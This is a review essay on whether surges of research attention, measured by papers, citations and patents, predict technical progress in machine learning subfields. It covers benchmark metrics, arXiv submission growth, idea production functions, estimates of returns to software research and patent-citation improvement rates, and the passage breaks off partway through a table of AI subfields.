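# Does research attention predict technical progress in machine learning subfields?

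## How research attention and technical progress are measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by finding patterns in data, instead of following rules fully written by a programmer. Each of its subfields centers on a method or a task. Computer vision, for instance, deals with images, and meta-learning with systems that get better at learning new tasks. A subfield can grow from a few dozen active researchers to thousands in a few years, and can lose them nearly as fast.

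Research attention means the papers, researchers, citations, money and publicity that a subfield receives in a period. Technical progress means a measured improvement in what its methods can do, or in the resources they need to do it. No single study has settled whether surges of attention come before technical progress, follow it, or have little to do with it, partly because both are hard to measure. If attention is a leading indicator, meaning that it rises before progress does, then it is a sensible guide to what to fund or study, but if it is a lagging indicator, people who follow it will arrive after the gains have begun and perhaps after the easy ones have been made.

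### The measures and their defects

| Measure | What it records | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Preprints and publications that appear in a period | One piece of work can yield several papers |
| Researchers | Distinct authors on those papers | Misses company staff who do not publish |
| Citations | References from later papers | Arrive late, and often reward gains already made |
| Grants | Public and charitable awards | Lag behind the ideas they pay for, and omit corporate research |
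| Investment | Money from companies and investors | Companies seldom break spending down by method |
| Media mentions | News stories and online posts | Track publicity, deserved or not |
| Benchmark scores | Results on a fixed test, usually a dataset with a scoring rule | Have a ceiling, and move only when somebody tries the test |
| Algorithmic efficiency | How much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance | Requires fair reruns of old methods, which few people do |
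| Deployed use | Products and users that rely on a method | Depends on price, regulation and marketing as well as on the method |

Each attention count also depends on which papers, people or patents are included in the field, and that choice can change the apparent trend. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, applied four ways of identifying AI patents to American patents granted from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 67,187 AI patents, while a machine-learning classifier from the US patent office found 595,047. Only 1.36% of the patents identified by at least one method were identified by all four. Two methods showed growth slowing in recent years, and the other two showed it speeding up. The boundaries of a subfield such as meta-learning are unlikely to be any clearer than those of AI as a whole.

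Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, point out that mentions in the news and on social networks show a response to a paper sooner than citations do. They compare five AI subfields over 2000–2024, using 106,622 conference papers and twelve indicators covering impact and dissemination, collaboration, and authorship. None of the indicators measures whether the methods improved, which is typical of work that measures attention well.

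Benchmarks are the usual remedy. The best result that anyone has reported on a benchmark up to a given date is the state of the art, and the series of such records gives a curve over time. Curves on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a gain of two points means one thing on one test and something else on another. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, deal with this by expressing each new record as a share of all the improvement seen on that benchmark:

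$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the current record, $R_{i-1}$ the one before it, $A$ the first record and $M$ the last. Suppose the records on a test are 60, 70, 72 and 80. The total improvement $M - A$ is 20 points, so the three steps have relative improvements of 10/20 = 0.5, 2/20 = 0.1 and 8/20 = 0.4.

The shares add up to 1 on every benchmark, even one that rose only from 60 to 61, so the formula measures when the improvement came but not how large it was. It also works only in hindsight, because $M$ isn't known until the series ends. If a fifth record of 100 arrives, $M - A$ becomes 40 and the new step's share is 0.5. The earlier shares halve to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.2, so a step that looked like a burst at the time now appears half as large.

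Raw scores are hard to interpret at both ends of the scale. As Ott and colleagues explain, random guessing earns 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, so the baseline is 50%, not 0%. At the top, mislabelled examples can prevent even a perfect method from getting a perfect score. Equal gains in accuracy are also not equally hard, since going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 60% to 61% removes one error in forty.

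A flat score curve is the hardest to interpret when studying whether attention predicts progress. Ott and colleagues list three explanations for it: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached the ceiling. If researchers have lost interest, attention has fallen and measured progress has stopped, but the curve doesn't show whether the methods could have improved further.

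Research attention can also raise a record without any technical progress, because it brings more attempts and the record is the highest of many noisy test scores. If every team used an equally good method and luck shifted each score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of two attempts would on average land about 0.6 points above the true level, the best of ten about 1.5, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), a paper arguing for the publication of negative results, cites an analysis of competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. In several of them, the winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

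Karl and colleagues also describe a case in which models with good benchmark results were not useful in practice. During the coronavirus pandemic, researchers rushed to build models that detected the disease or predicted its course. A review by Roberts and others found 2,212 relevant studies and examined the 62 that passed quality screening. None of the proposed models was of any clinical use. Yet the number of papers had risen in one of the sharpest increases for any medical application of machine learning, and the published accuracy figures also suggested progress.

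### How the two could be related

Suppose, then, that good measurements show attention and progress rising together in some subfield. At least three mechanisms would produce that pattern.

Research attention may cause technical progress because more people can try more ideas, build shared software and find errors in each other's work. But each newcomer may add less than the last as a subfield becomes crowded.

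Technical gains may attract research attention. In that case, researchers move towards a striking result, funders follow them, and the number of papers grows after the success.

A third factor, most obviously cheaper computation, may drive both research attention and technical progress. Cheaper computation lets an old method work at a scale where it never had before, and lets many more people afford to experiment with it. Computing power also varies across research groups, and Karl and colleagues note that researchers often treat it as a confounding variable in experimental results, one that can make an ordinary method look superior.

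These mechanisms can operate at the same time. An early result can attract newcomers, whose work produces the next result, which attracts more people. A forecaster can use attention as a signal even if computation causes all the progress, as long as the papers come first. But a funder who hopes to speed up a subfield by paying more people to join it needs to know that attention itself causes progress.

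Timing alone will not always distinguish the mechanisms, because benchmark records are usually first published in papers. Each such paper adds one to the attention count on the same day that its record adds to the measure of progress, so some correlation between the two is built into the data.

### What a test of prediction needs

To test fairly whether attention predicts progress, an analyst defines a surge in attention in advance, measures attention up to some date, and counts only the gains made after that date.

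Testing whether research attention predicts progress requires a base rate and a measure of precision. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the whole group, and precision is the share of positive predictions that come true. In a hypothetical set of 100 subfields, 20 go on to make large gains, so the base rate is 20%. If attention surged in 25 of the subfields and 10 of those made large gains, a surge has a precision of 40%. That is double the base rate, which makes a surge a useful signal.

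If 50 subfields had surged instead, and the same 10 of them had succeeded, precision would fall to 20%, the same as the base rate, and a surge would not help predict success. A historian who looked only at the 20 successes could not distinguish the two cases, because half of the successes surged beforehand in both. The historian would also need to count the subfields that surged and failed.

Subfields that drew attention but made little progress are the hardest to find. Karl and colleagues complain that a method is unlikely to be published if it does not beat the state of the art, so there are few records of failed efforts. A sample of subfields that people still remember, or that still get a textbook chapter, leaves out many of the failures. Case histories of famous successes can show how attention and gains interact, but they can't be used to estimate the signal's precision, which is the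 share of high-attention subfields that go on to make progress.

### Why paper counts are a weaker signal in 2026

Paper counts are the easiest measure of attention to collect, and most in machine learning draw on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv's September submissions more than doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in 2026. Boboris, who writes for arXiv, names AI tools as one driver of the increase. Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month as a stopgap.

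The cap did not bring the total down. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports 42,152 submissions in October, another record. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, quoted by Gault (2026), blamed a relatively small proportion of authors for a large number of low-quality papers. But an analysis by Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, suggests that the total kept rising partly because more people were submitting papers. In mathematics, where submissions doubled in a year, Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth to a larger number of distinct authors. Only 23.5% of the mathematics papers in September 2026 had any author with three or more papers that month, so the cap could have held back at most that share. Counting researchers instead of papers would not have removed the jump, since the number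 of authors jumped too.

The growth of machine learning on arXiv reflects more than machine-written papers. Contaldi finds two separate breaks in arXiv's growth and attributes the first to a real expansion of AI research. From 2022 to 2025, arXiv's main AI category grew by 47% a year and its language-processing category by 44%, while papers with no computer science listing kept growing at their earlier rate of about 8%. The second break, in early 2026, followed the release of AI agents that can carry out long pieces of work unaided. It appeared mainly outside computer science, and neither the main AI category nor the language-processing category rose above its existing trend.

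That is some reassurance about machine learning counts, but I would not lean on it heavily.

The trend for those categories comes from 2022–2025, so it includes any increase from AI-assisted writing in those years. Computer scientists adopted such writing early. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, estimates that AI-modified text grew most and fastest in computer science.

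Researchers disagree about how much AI writing tools raise output. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a text detector to find the first month in which each author posted an apparently AI-assisted abstract. On arXiv, these authors' output after that month was 36.2% higher relative to similar non-adopters. The data end in June 2024, and the estimate excludes the core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research doesn't distort it.

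Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object to dating an author's adoption of the tools by their first flagged paper. If the detector flags each paper with probability $p$, an author who posts $n$ papers in a month has a $1 - (1-p)^n$ chance of getting at least one flag. With $p$ at 0.1, that is 10% for one paper and 41% for five. First flags therefore tend to fall in busy months, and the month before, which by definition has no flag, tends to be quiet. Later output then appears to rise relative to that quiet month even if the tools have no effect. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got an average effect of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 with the detector.

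In reply, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, used 2023 papers to identify LLM adopters, then compared the adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% to 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. This comparison avoids the dating problem but has no control group, and they do not claim that LLMs caused the rise. A modest positive link seems more likely than none. The same dating problem would affect an analyst who dated a surge in a subfield from its first widely cited paper, because busy months are more likely to contain such a paper.

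Changes in the quality of papers matter as much as changes in their number. Kusumegi and colleagues found that among papers written without AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to be published. Among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex prose were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared in the review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of effort, but readers can no longer use it to tell serious work from filler.

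Changes in arXiv's rules and in counting methods also add noise to paper counts. Gault lists three earlier changes that arXiv made within about a year: it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, required endorsements for new authors, and introduced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work. Each can change the number of papers on a topic while interest in it stays the same. The size of the boom is also uncertain. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's main AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Contaldi, who counts a paper in every category that lists it, finds growth of about 40% a year, which roughly doubles the count in two years.

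Comparing a subfield's share of papers with its neighbours' shares in the same months partly corrects for this, because any general inflation cancels out. The correction works only if AI-assisted writing is spread evenly across subfields, but the 2025 estimates of AI-modified text were higher in crowded research areas. This would make popular subfields look even more popular. The problem affects forecasts that start from 2026 paper counts, but not historical studies that stop before 2022.

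## How much progress extra research effort buys

If research attention speeds up technical progress, a funder will want to know by how much. Economists approach this with an idea production function, an equation relating the rate of progress to research effort and to the progress already made. A standard version, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

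Here $A$ is the level of a technology, for example how efficiently a method uses computation, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises. $R$ is research effort, often a count of researchers. The constant $\theta$ sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps at a given moment, and $\phi$ describes how past progress affects new progress.

If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If $\lambda$ is below 1, each researcher contributes less as more people work on the same thing, an effect known as crowding, or "stepping on toes" among economists. With $\lambda = 0.5$, doubling the researchers raises the rate of progress by 41% ($2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$), so each researcher contributes 29% less. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the rate rises by 23%, and a subfield would need about ten times as many researchers to double its speed. Crowding lowers progress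 per researcher even if discoveries are no harder to make than before.

A positive $\phi$ means that earlier discoveries help with later ones, as shared software and good baselines do, while a negative $\phi$ means that researchers made the easy discoveries first. When $\phi$ is between 0 and 1, both are partly true. With $\phi = 0.5$, a technology that is four times as advanced improves twice as fast in absolute terms but half as fast in percentage terms.

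The two exponents combine into one number, the returns to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

When effort and technology both grow at steady percentage rates, $r$ equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of effort. It also determines the eventual gain from a surge in effort. Suppose a subfield's effort jumps to double its old trend and stays there. As long as $\phi$ is below 1, the technology grows faster for a while and then returns to its old growth rate, ending up $2^r$ times as advanced as it would have been. That is a doubling when $r = 1$ and a 19% gain when $r = 0.25$. In this model, a surge of attention comes before a gain, but the faster growth fades unless effort keeps accelerating.

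### Rising effort and falling productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress across a range of industries, products and firms. They found that effort was rising substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The added researchers sustained progress for four decades but didn't speed it up, so a forecast of faster progress based on their growing number would have been wrong.

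The main objection to Bloom and colleagues' result concerns how they measure progress. Clancy's review of the debate, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable agreement about the data and attributes the result to a particular way of measuring. Bloom and colleagues ask how much effort it takes to sustain exponential growth, or growth by a constant percentage. Suppose a fixed team adds 10 units a year to a technology. That is 10% growth when the level is 100, but only 5% when it is 200. Measured in percentages, the team's productivity has halved, even though it still adds the same number of units each year. Percentages are a natural choice for chips, but benchmark scores have no natural unit, so the same dispute is harder to settle in machine learning.

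A second problem is that research effort is hard to measure for a single field. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but could not track the research effort behind it over time because work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Machine learning subfields present much the same problem, since they borrow chips, software and network designs from neighbouring fields.

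*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tests whether research effort affects progress, using the same American data as Bloom and colleagues. Progress is measured by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. From 1948 to 2014 it grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15%, which gives an $r$ of about 0.27. But when the paper compared the fitted model with one in which effort has no influence ($\lambda = 0$), it could not reject the no-influence model (p = 0.13).

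This is because both series rise smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 yearly observations are worth about three independent ones for separating $\lambda$ from $\phi$. The curves would look nearly the same if the technology had improved by itself while the number of researchers happened to grow. Measuring crowding requires effort that changes pace irregularly, so surges and slumps in a subfield are more informative than decades of steady growth.

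### Tests on machine learning benchmarks

Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, comes closest to directly testing the relation between research effort and progress in machine learning. It covers 93 benchmarks and infers effort from publications. Besiroglu found that strong crowding made extra researchers add much less than their numbers would suggest, though past progress made further progress easier. The estimated fall in research productivity ranged from 4% to 26%, depending on the subfield and the model. The estimates all show a decline, but they vary too much to be useful for planning a budget.

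Research productivity can appear to fall when a test score nears its ceiling. Suppose a team of constant size halves the errors on a test every year, raising accuracy from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%. Its yearly gain shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5 to 2.5, even though the proportional cut in errors stays at 50%.

The other difficulty is reverse causation, since researchers move towards subfields where they expect results. Effort will seem more productive than it is if they arrive during a run of easy gains, and less productive if they arrive just as the easy gains run out, as the crowd drawn by a famous result might. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for their own estimates but did not find one that was convincing and had enough data.

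Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, reach a more cheerful figure. They combine 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into one index of the state of the art, and relate it to computing resources $K$ and labour $L$ through

$$Y = A K^{0.2} L^{0.8}$$

In their equation, $A$ is a general productivity factor and $Y$ is output. An exponent of 0.8 on labour implies that doubling the researchers raises output by 74%, which would be mild crowding. However, the 0.8 is the share of value added that American research and development firms pay to employees, not an estimate from AI data. That share equals labour's contribution only if markets are competitive and doubling both inputs exactly doubles output. Their count of labour also includes all computer scientists and systems analysts. The equation fits the index reasonably well ($R^2$ = 0.73), but there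 are only 14 observations and every series has a trend.

The index is also a flawed test of attention because it gives more weight to benchmarks with more contributions and rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks. When a subfield attracts many researchers, the index will therefore rise partly because of their numbers. Douglas and Verstyuk also use papers and patents to measure output, whereas Besiroglu used publications to measure effort, so the same rise in papers would count as progress in one study and attention in the other.

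### Returns to software research

Software efficiency is a cleaner measure of progress than a benchmark score, because it has a natural unit (computation saved) and no obvious short-run ceiling. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted each new version's gain in playing strength into the computation it saved. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on the project's public testing platform.

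The fitted $\lambda$ was 0.39 (standard error 0.08), so doubling the tests sped up progress by about 31%. The returns $r$ were 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Here the model without any influence of effort did significantly worse (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted both models to the first 80% of the observations and scored them on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the model that included effort, which they describe as only a slight advantage. One qualification is that they placed the cut so that the first part included the largest jump in the series, which came in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions.

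A popular shortcut estimates $r$ by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This is valid only when both rates have been steady for long enough. In chess, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for efficiency growth over about a decade, and measured effort by the number of distinct authors. They began with a very wide range of plausible values for $r$ and used that figure to narrow it.

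| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns $r$ | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months (2012–2022) | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months (2015–2019) | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years (1997–2018) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimization under linear constraints) | 6.3 years (1998–2018) | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

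In computer vision, the interval implies that permanently doubling the number of authors would leave efficiency between 1.8 and 5.4 times as high. These figures barely constrain the effect of crowding on its own. The 90% interval for $\lambda$ in computer vision runs from 0.29 to 6.02, which includes both severe crowding and newcomers making one another far more productive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this study the most detailed so far on returns to software research, and repeats its authors' view that the evidence is not conclusive.

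Later work focuses on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put $r$ at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) measures efficiency mainly by the computation needed to run a model, whereas the earlier estimates used the computation needed to train one. It puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5, and cites staff growth of 0.85 to 0.88 log points. If staff were the only input, $r$ would be between 1.05 and 1.08.

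The agreement between the two figures offers only limited reassurance, because both come from the shortcut that went wrong for chess. The estimates of efficiency gains are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list yearly gains from 1.5-fold, for the training of small models, to tenfold, for all software improvements together. With effort growing threefold, these imply an $r$ of 0.4 and 2.1. The estimate of effort growth may also be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that effort is now growing much faster.

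*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds two objections. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period behind these estimates, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of better software. The number of authors also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the field, and this problem is worst for small subfields. If a hypothetical subfield grows from 50 authors to 400 while efficiency quadruples, $r$ is 0.67, which implies weak returns. If the analyst also includes a neighbouring field that supplies many of the ideas and grows from 5,000 authors to 10,000, total effort only about doubles and $r$ is 1.9, which implies very strong returns.

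Head counts also leave out equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, used American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and found that research equipment and researchers are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. In machine learning, the scarce equipment is computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. In that case, if the computation behind one such model quadruples while a company's research computing doubles, the company can run only half as many of these experiments, however many people it hires. Cunningham and colleagues judge Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure this limit inconclusive. If the limit is real, a surge of researchers without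 a matching surge of computing will increase the number of papers more than it increases technical progress.

### Do large fields narrow their own search?

The exponent $\lambda$ measures crowding but doesn't explain it. Crowding may occur because many people run nearly the same experiment, or because researchers in large fields overlook new ideas. Johan Chu and James Evans argued for the second explanation in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). They reasoned that when a field publishes many papers each year, readers and reviewers have no time to absorb unfamiliar work, so they fall back on well-known papers. Their citation data fit this account. In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already well cited, the list of most-cited papers changed less, and a new paper was less likely to join it.

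Park, Leahey and Funk reported a related decline in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023). Their index classifies later papers by whether they cite a given work, its references, or both. Papers that cite the work but not its references count as evidence of disruption, since the work has displaced what came before. Papers that cite both count as evidence of consolidation, and papers that cite only the references pull the index towards zero. If seven later papers cite only the work, three cite both, and ten cite only the references, the index is (7 − 3)/20, or 0.2. Across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, the average fell steeply over several decades.

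Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed the fall largely to faulty records. A paper whose references are missing from the database automatically scores 1, the maximum, because no later paper can be counted as citing them. Such gaps are more common among old papers. Park and colleagues replied that a significant decline remains after excluding papers with missing references. Petersen and colleagues noted separately that reference lists have grown longer, which gives later papers more chances to cite something on them. Clancy's *Science is getting harder* reviews wider evidence that discoveries have become smaller on average, so the general claim doesn't rest on this index alone. The index has a more basic weakness for machine learning, because a method that halves the cost of an existing technique is technical progress but would probably score as consolidating.

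The most direct evidence on computing is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. It measured how narrow attention was by taking each paper's ten most distinctive keywords and calculating a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was introduced. It then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, systems and theory, 54% ended in AI.

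This partly supports Chu and Evans and partly contradicts them. Attention did narrow in a very large field. But computer science had been growing since 1990, and if size alone caused narrowing, the coefficient should have risen gradually from well before 2017. Lu and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to researchers being drawn to a winning method. The two studies are also hard to compare, because Lu and colleagues measure keywords while Chu and Evans measure citations, and Lu and colleagues have little citation data from before 2012.

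Their larger claim is that new ideas come in cycles. They treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They call a noun a "stable" idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years, and count it as dead after three years without that status. By this count, new ideas surged after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom, and again after the Transformer. Each surge faded, and the stock of active ideas then fell below the level a smooth growth curve would predict, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer.

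Counting new nouns is a poor way to count new ideas. New techniques often reuse old words. "Attention", "diffusion" and "agent" were all in use long before they gained their current technical meanings, so the count would miss them as new ideas, but it would include a new product name that ten papers mention. The threshold of ten papers also stays fixed while the number of papers grows. In a year with 100,000 papers, a noun must appear in one paper in 10,000 to qualify, but in a year with 500,000 papers, one in 50,000 is enough. The count can therefore rise with the number of papers even when researchers have no more new ideas. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second noun-extraction program and with whole noun phrases, and the cycles remained. This rules out a quirk of the software, but the same fixed threshold applies to the phrases.

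The evidence for steeper exhaustion is even weaker. Lu and colleagues fit a curve with six adjustable parameters to each cycle, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly values. A curve that flexible can fit almost any data, so the good fit is weak support for the theory. The most recent downturn, during the boom in large language models, depends on the final years of a database that they copied in December 2025. A noun counts as stable in 2024 only if it appears often enough in 2025, and papers that the database had not yet indexed would lower its 2025 count. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this period is too short for a definite conclusion.

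The study's most important limitation is that it does not measure performance. Cunningham and colleagues note that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Lu and colleagues find that attention was narrowing and ideas were running out during the same years. Concentrating on one design may have reduced the field's variety and so prevented some later breakthrough, but it did not stop rapid gains within that design.

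Lu and colleagues also applied their measure to structural biology. Cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, transformed that field in the 2010s. The share of new ideas had already begun to fall by late 2015, when the journal *Nature Methods* named the technique method of the year. This order of events bears on whether attention leads or lags progress.

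## Whether patents and citations predict faster improvement

In structural biology, new ideas were running out before recognition peaked, but one field can't show whether that order is common. Patents allow a wider comparison, because patent offices hold records on hundreds of technologies and engineers have measured how fast some of them improved. Some studies skip this comparison and assume that growth in patenting reflects improvement. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022), for example, measures improvement in AI by the growth of AI patents and their share of all patents.

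### Patent volume and early citations in 28 technologies

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, tested the assumption. Their outcome was the improvement rate, the yearly exponential rate at which a technology's performance rises. If performance is $q_0$ in year $t_0$, then in year $t$ it is

$$q_t = q_0 e^{k(t-t_0)}$$

where $k$ is the improvement rate. A $k$ of 0.1 means growth of about 10.5% a year, and a $k$ of 0.69 means that performance doubles every year. Each technology has its own measure of performance, such as watts per dollar for solar panels.

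For 28 technologies, from milling machines to genome sequencing, they collected the American patents granted between 1976 and mid-2013. The smallest set had 154 patents and the largest 149,491. They then correlated ten features of each set with $k$, including these:

| Feature of a technology's patents | Correlation with $k$ | p |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | 0.33 | 0.085 |
| Share of references that go to scientific literature | 0.20 | 0.30 |
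| Average citations received, at any time | 0.48 | 0.009 |
| Average year of publication | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| Average age of the patents they cite | −0.59 | 0.001 |
| Average citations received within three years | 0.76 | 0.0000026 |

Benson and Magee used the number of patents as their measure of research effort and found no statistically significant relation between it and the improvement rate. Even if the correlation of 0.33 is real, patent counts account for only 11% of the differences in improvement rate between technologies, while early citations account for more than half. When Benson and Magee repeatedly split the technologies into random halves, the correlation varied much less for early citations (a standard deviation of 0.07) than for patent counts (0.20).

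Early citations may provide information that a raw patent count lacks, because the count gives patents that nobody used the same weight as those that others built on. A patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so a citation within three years suggests that another inventor has already taken up the idea. A technology in which this happens quickly can go through more rounds of improvement in a decade.

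The number of patents in a technology may also matter little because most of the useful ideas come from outside it. About 90% of the citations in these patents are to inventions from other technologies. Benson and Magee argue that the world's growing stock of inventions is equally available to every technology, and that technologies differ mainly in how well they can use it to improve performance.

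Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, suggest one reason for the difference. In some technologies, a change to one component forces changes to others, which slows improvement. They counted six keywords that signal such interactions in the patents of 27 technologies, and improvement was faster where the words were rarer (r = 0.56, p = 0.002). If this is right, ease of improvement could be a third factor that both produces rapid gains and attracts inventors.

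However, citations are also a form of attention, and early citations rise when patenting grows. Suppose 100 patents appear in one three-year period, and each patent in the next period cites three of them. If the next period also has 100 patents, the first group averages three early citations. If patenting has doubled, the average is six, even though each new patent draws on the earlier ones no more than before. The strong correlation could partly reflect growing attention, which a total covering 37 years would not show.

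Twenty-eight cases are enough to detect a strong relation but not to rule out a moderate one. The 95% interval around the patent correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.05 to 0.63, so patent counts might have no relation to improvement or a fairly substantial one. For early citations, the interval is about 0.54 to 0.88. The difference between the two correlations is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.015 on a standard test for correlations that share the same cases), although early citations were the best of ten candidates, which inflates their correlation slightly.

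The study also can't show whether a technology improves faster after a surge in patents, because it compares fast technologies with slow ones and doesn't follow any of them through a surge. A technology that gained 10,000 patents steadily gets the same count as one that gained them all in five years. And $k$ is a single constant for each technology, so it can't reflect a speed-up after a surge.

Benson and Magee claim that their measures have some predictive power. The best two worked about as well when calculated from only the patents up to 2001, 12 years before the end of their data. But most of the performance records start decades before 2001, and eight of the 28 end before then, so for those eight the patents were not predicting later improvement. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the records in full.

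### From patents to a ranking of AI methods

In 2020 Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee replaced early citations with a measure called centrality. They treated patents as points in a network and citations as arrows between them. A patent's raw centrality is the number of citation paths that pass through it, which is the number of paths leading in times the number leading out. A patent with four paths in and five out has a raw centrality of 20.

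They then compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 shuffled networks. The shuffling kept the number of citations between each combination of patent class and year the same, so a patent gained no advantage from belonging to a growing class. Finally, they ranked each patent from 0 to 1 among patents of the same year. Because new patents have had little time to collect citations, each new patent takes the average score of the patents it cites.

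A regression on 30 technologies, the original 28 plus hybrid corn and permanent magnets, gave the formula

$$\hat{k} = e^{6.22\mu - 4.97} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average centrality of a technology's patents and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Raising $\mu$ by 0.1 multiplies the estimated improvement rate by about 1.9. Centrality explained 63% of the variation, slightly more than early citations had on their own. Since the shuffled networks hold the growth of each class constant, growing attention can't be the whole reason why citation patterns track improvement.

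*Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network* (Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, 2024) illustrates the difference between patent volume and centrality with wind power and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Wind power had 2,493 patents and MRI had 1,769, but the measured improvement rate was 0.092 for wind and 0.475 for MRI, or about 10% and 61% a year. Most of the wind patents had low centrality, and the formula ranked the two correctly, with estimates of 0.066 and 0.343. In other pairs, the technology with more patents improved faster. Integrated circuits, for example, had almost 150,000 patents and improved about four times as fast as wind power.

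*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Magee and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to 1,757 technologies that cover 97% of US patents. The estimates ranged from 1.9% a year for hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for a type of network management, and most of the fastest technologies were software. The number of patents in a technology had little relation to its estimated rate. This adds little evidence against patent volume as a predictor, because the formula calculates the rates from centrality and leaves volume out, and nobody has measured performance directly for most of these technologies.

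Rezazadegan and colleagues used the formula because AI has no overall measure of performance. They found 19,978 AI patents in data ending in September 2020, sorted them into subfields, and estimated a rate for each.

| Subfield | Estimated $k$ | Implied yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|
| *Methods* | | |
| Rule-based machine learning (learning many local rules from data) | 0.92 | 2.5 |
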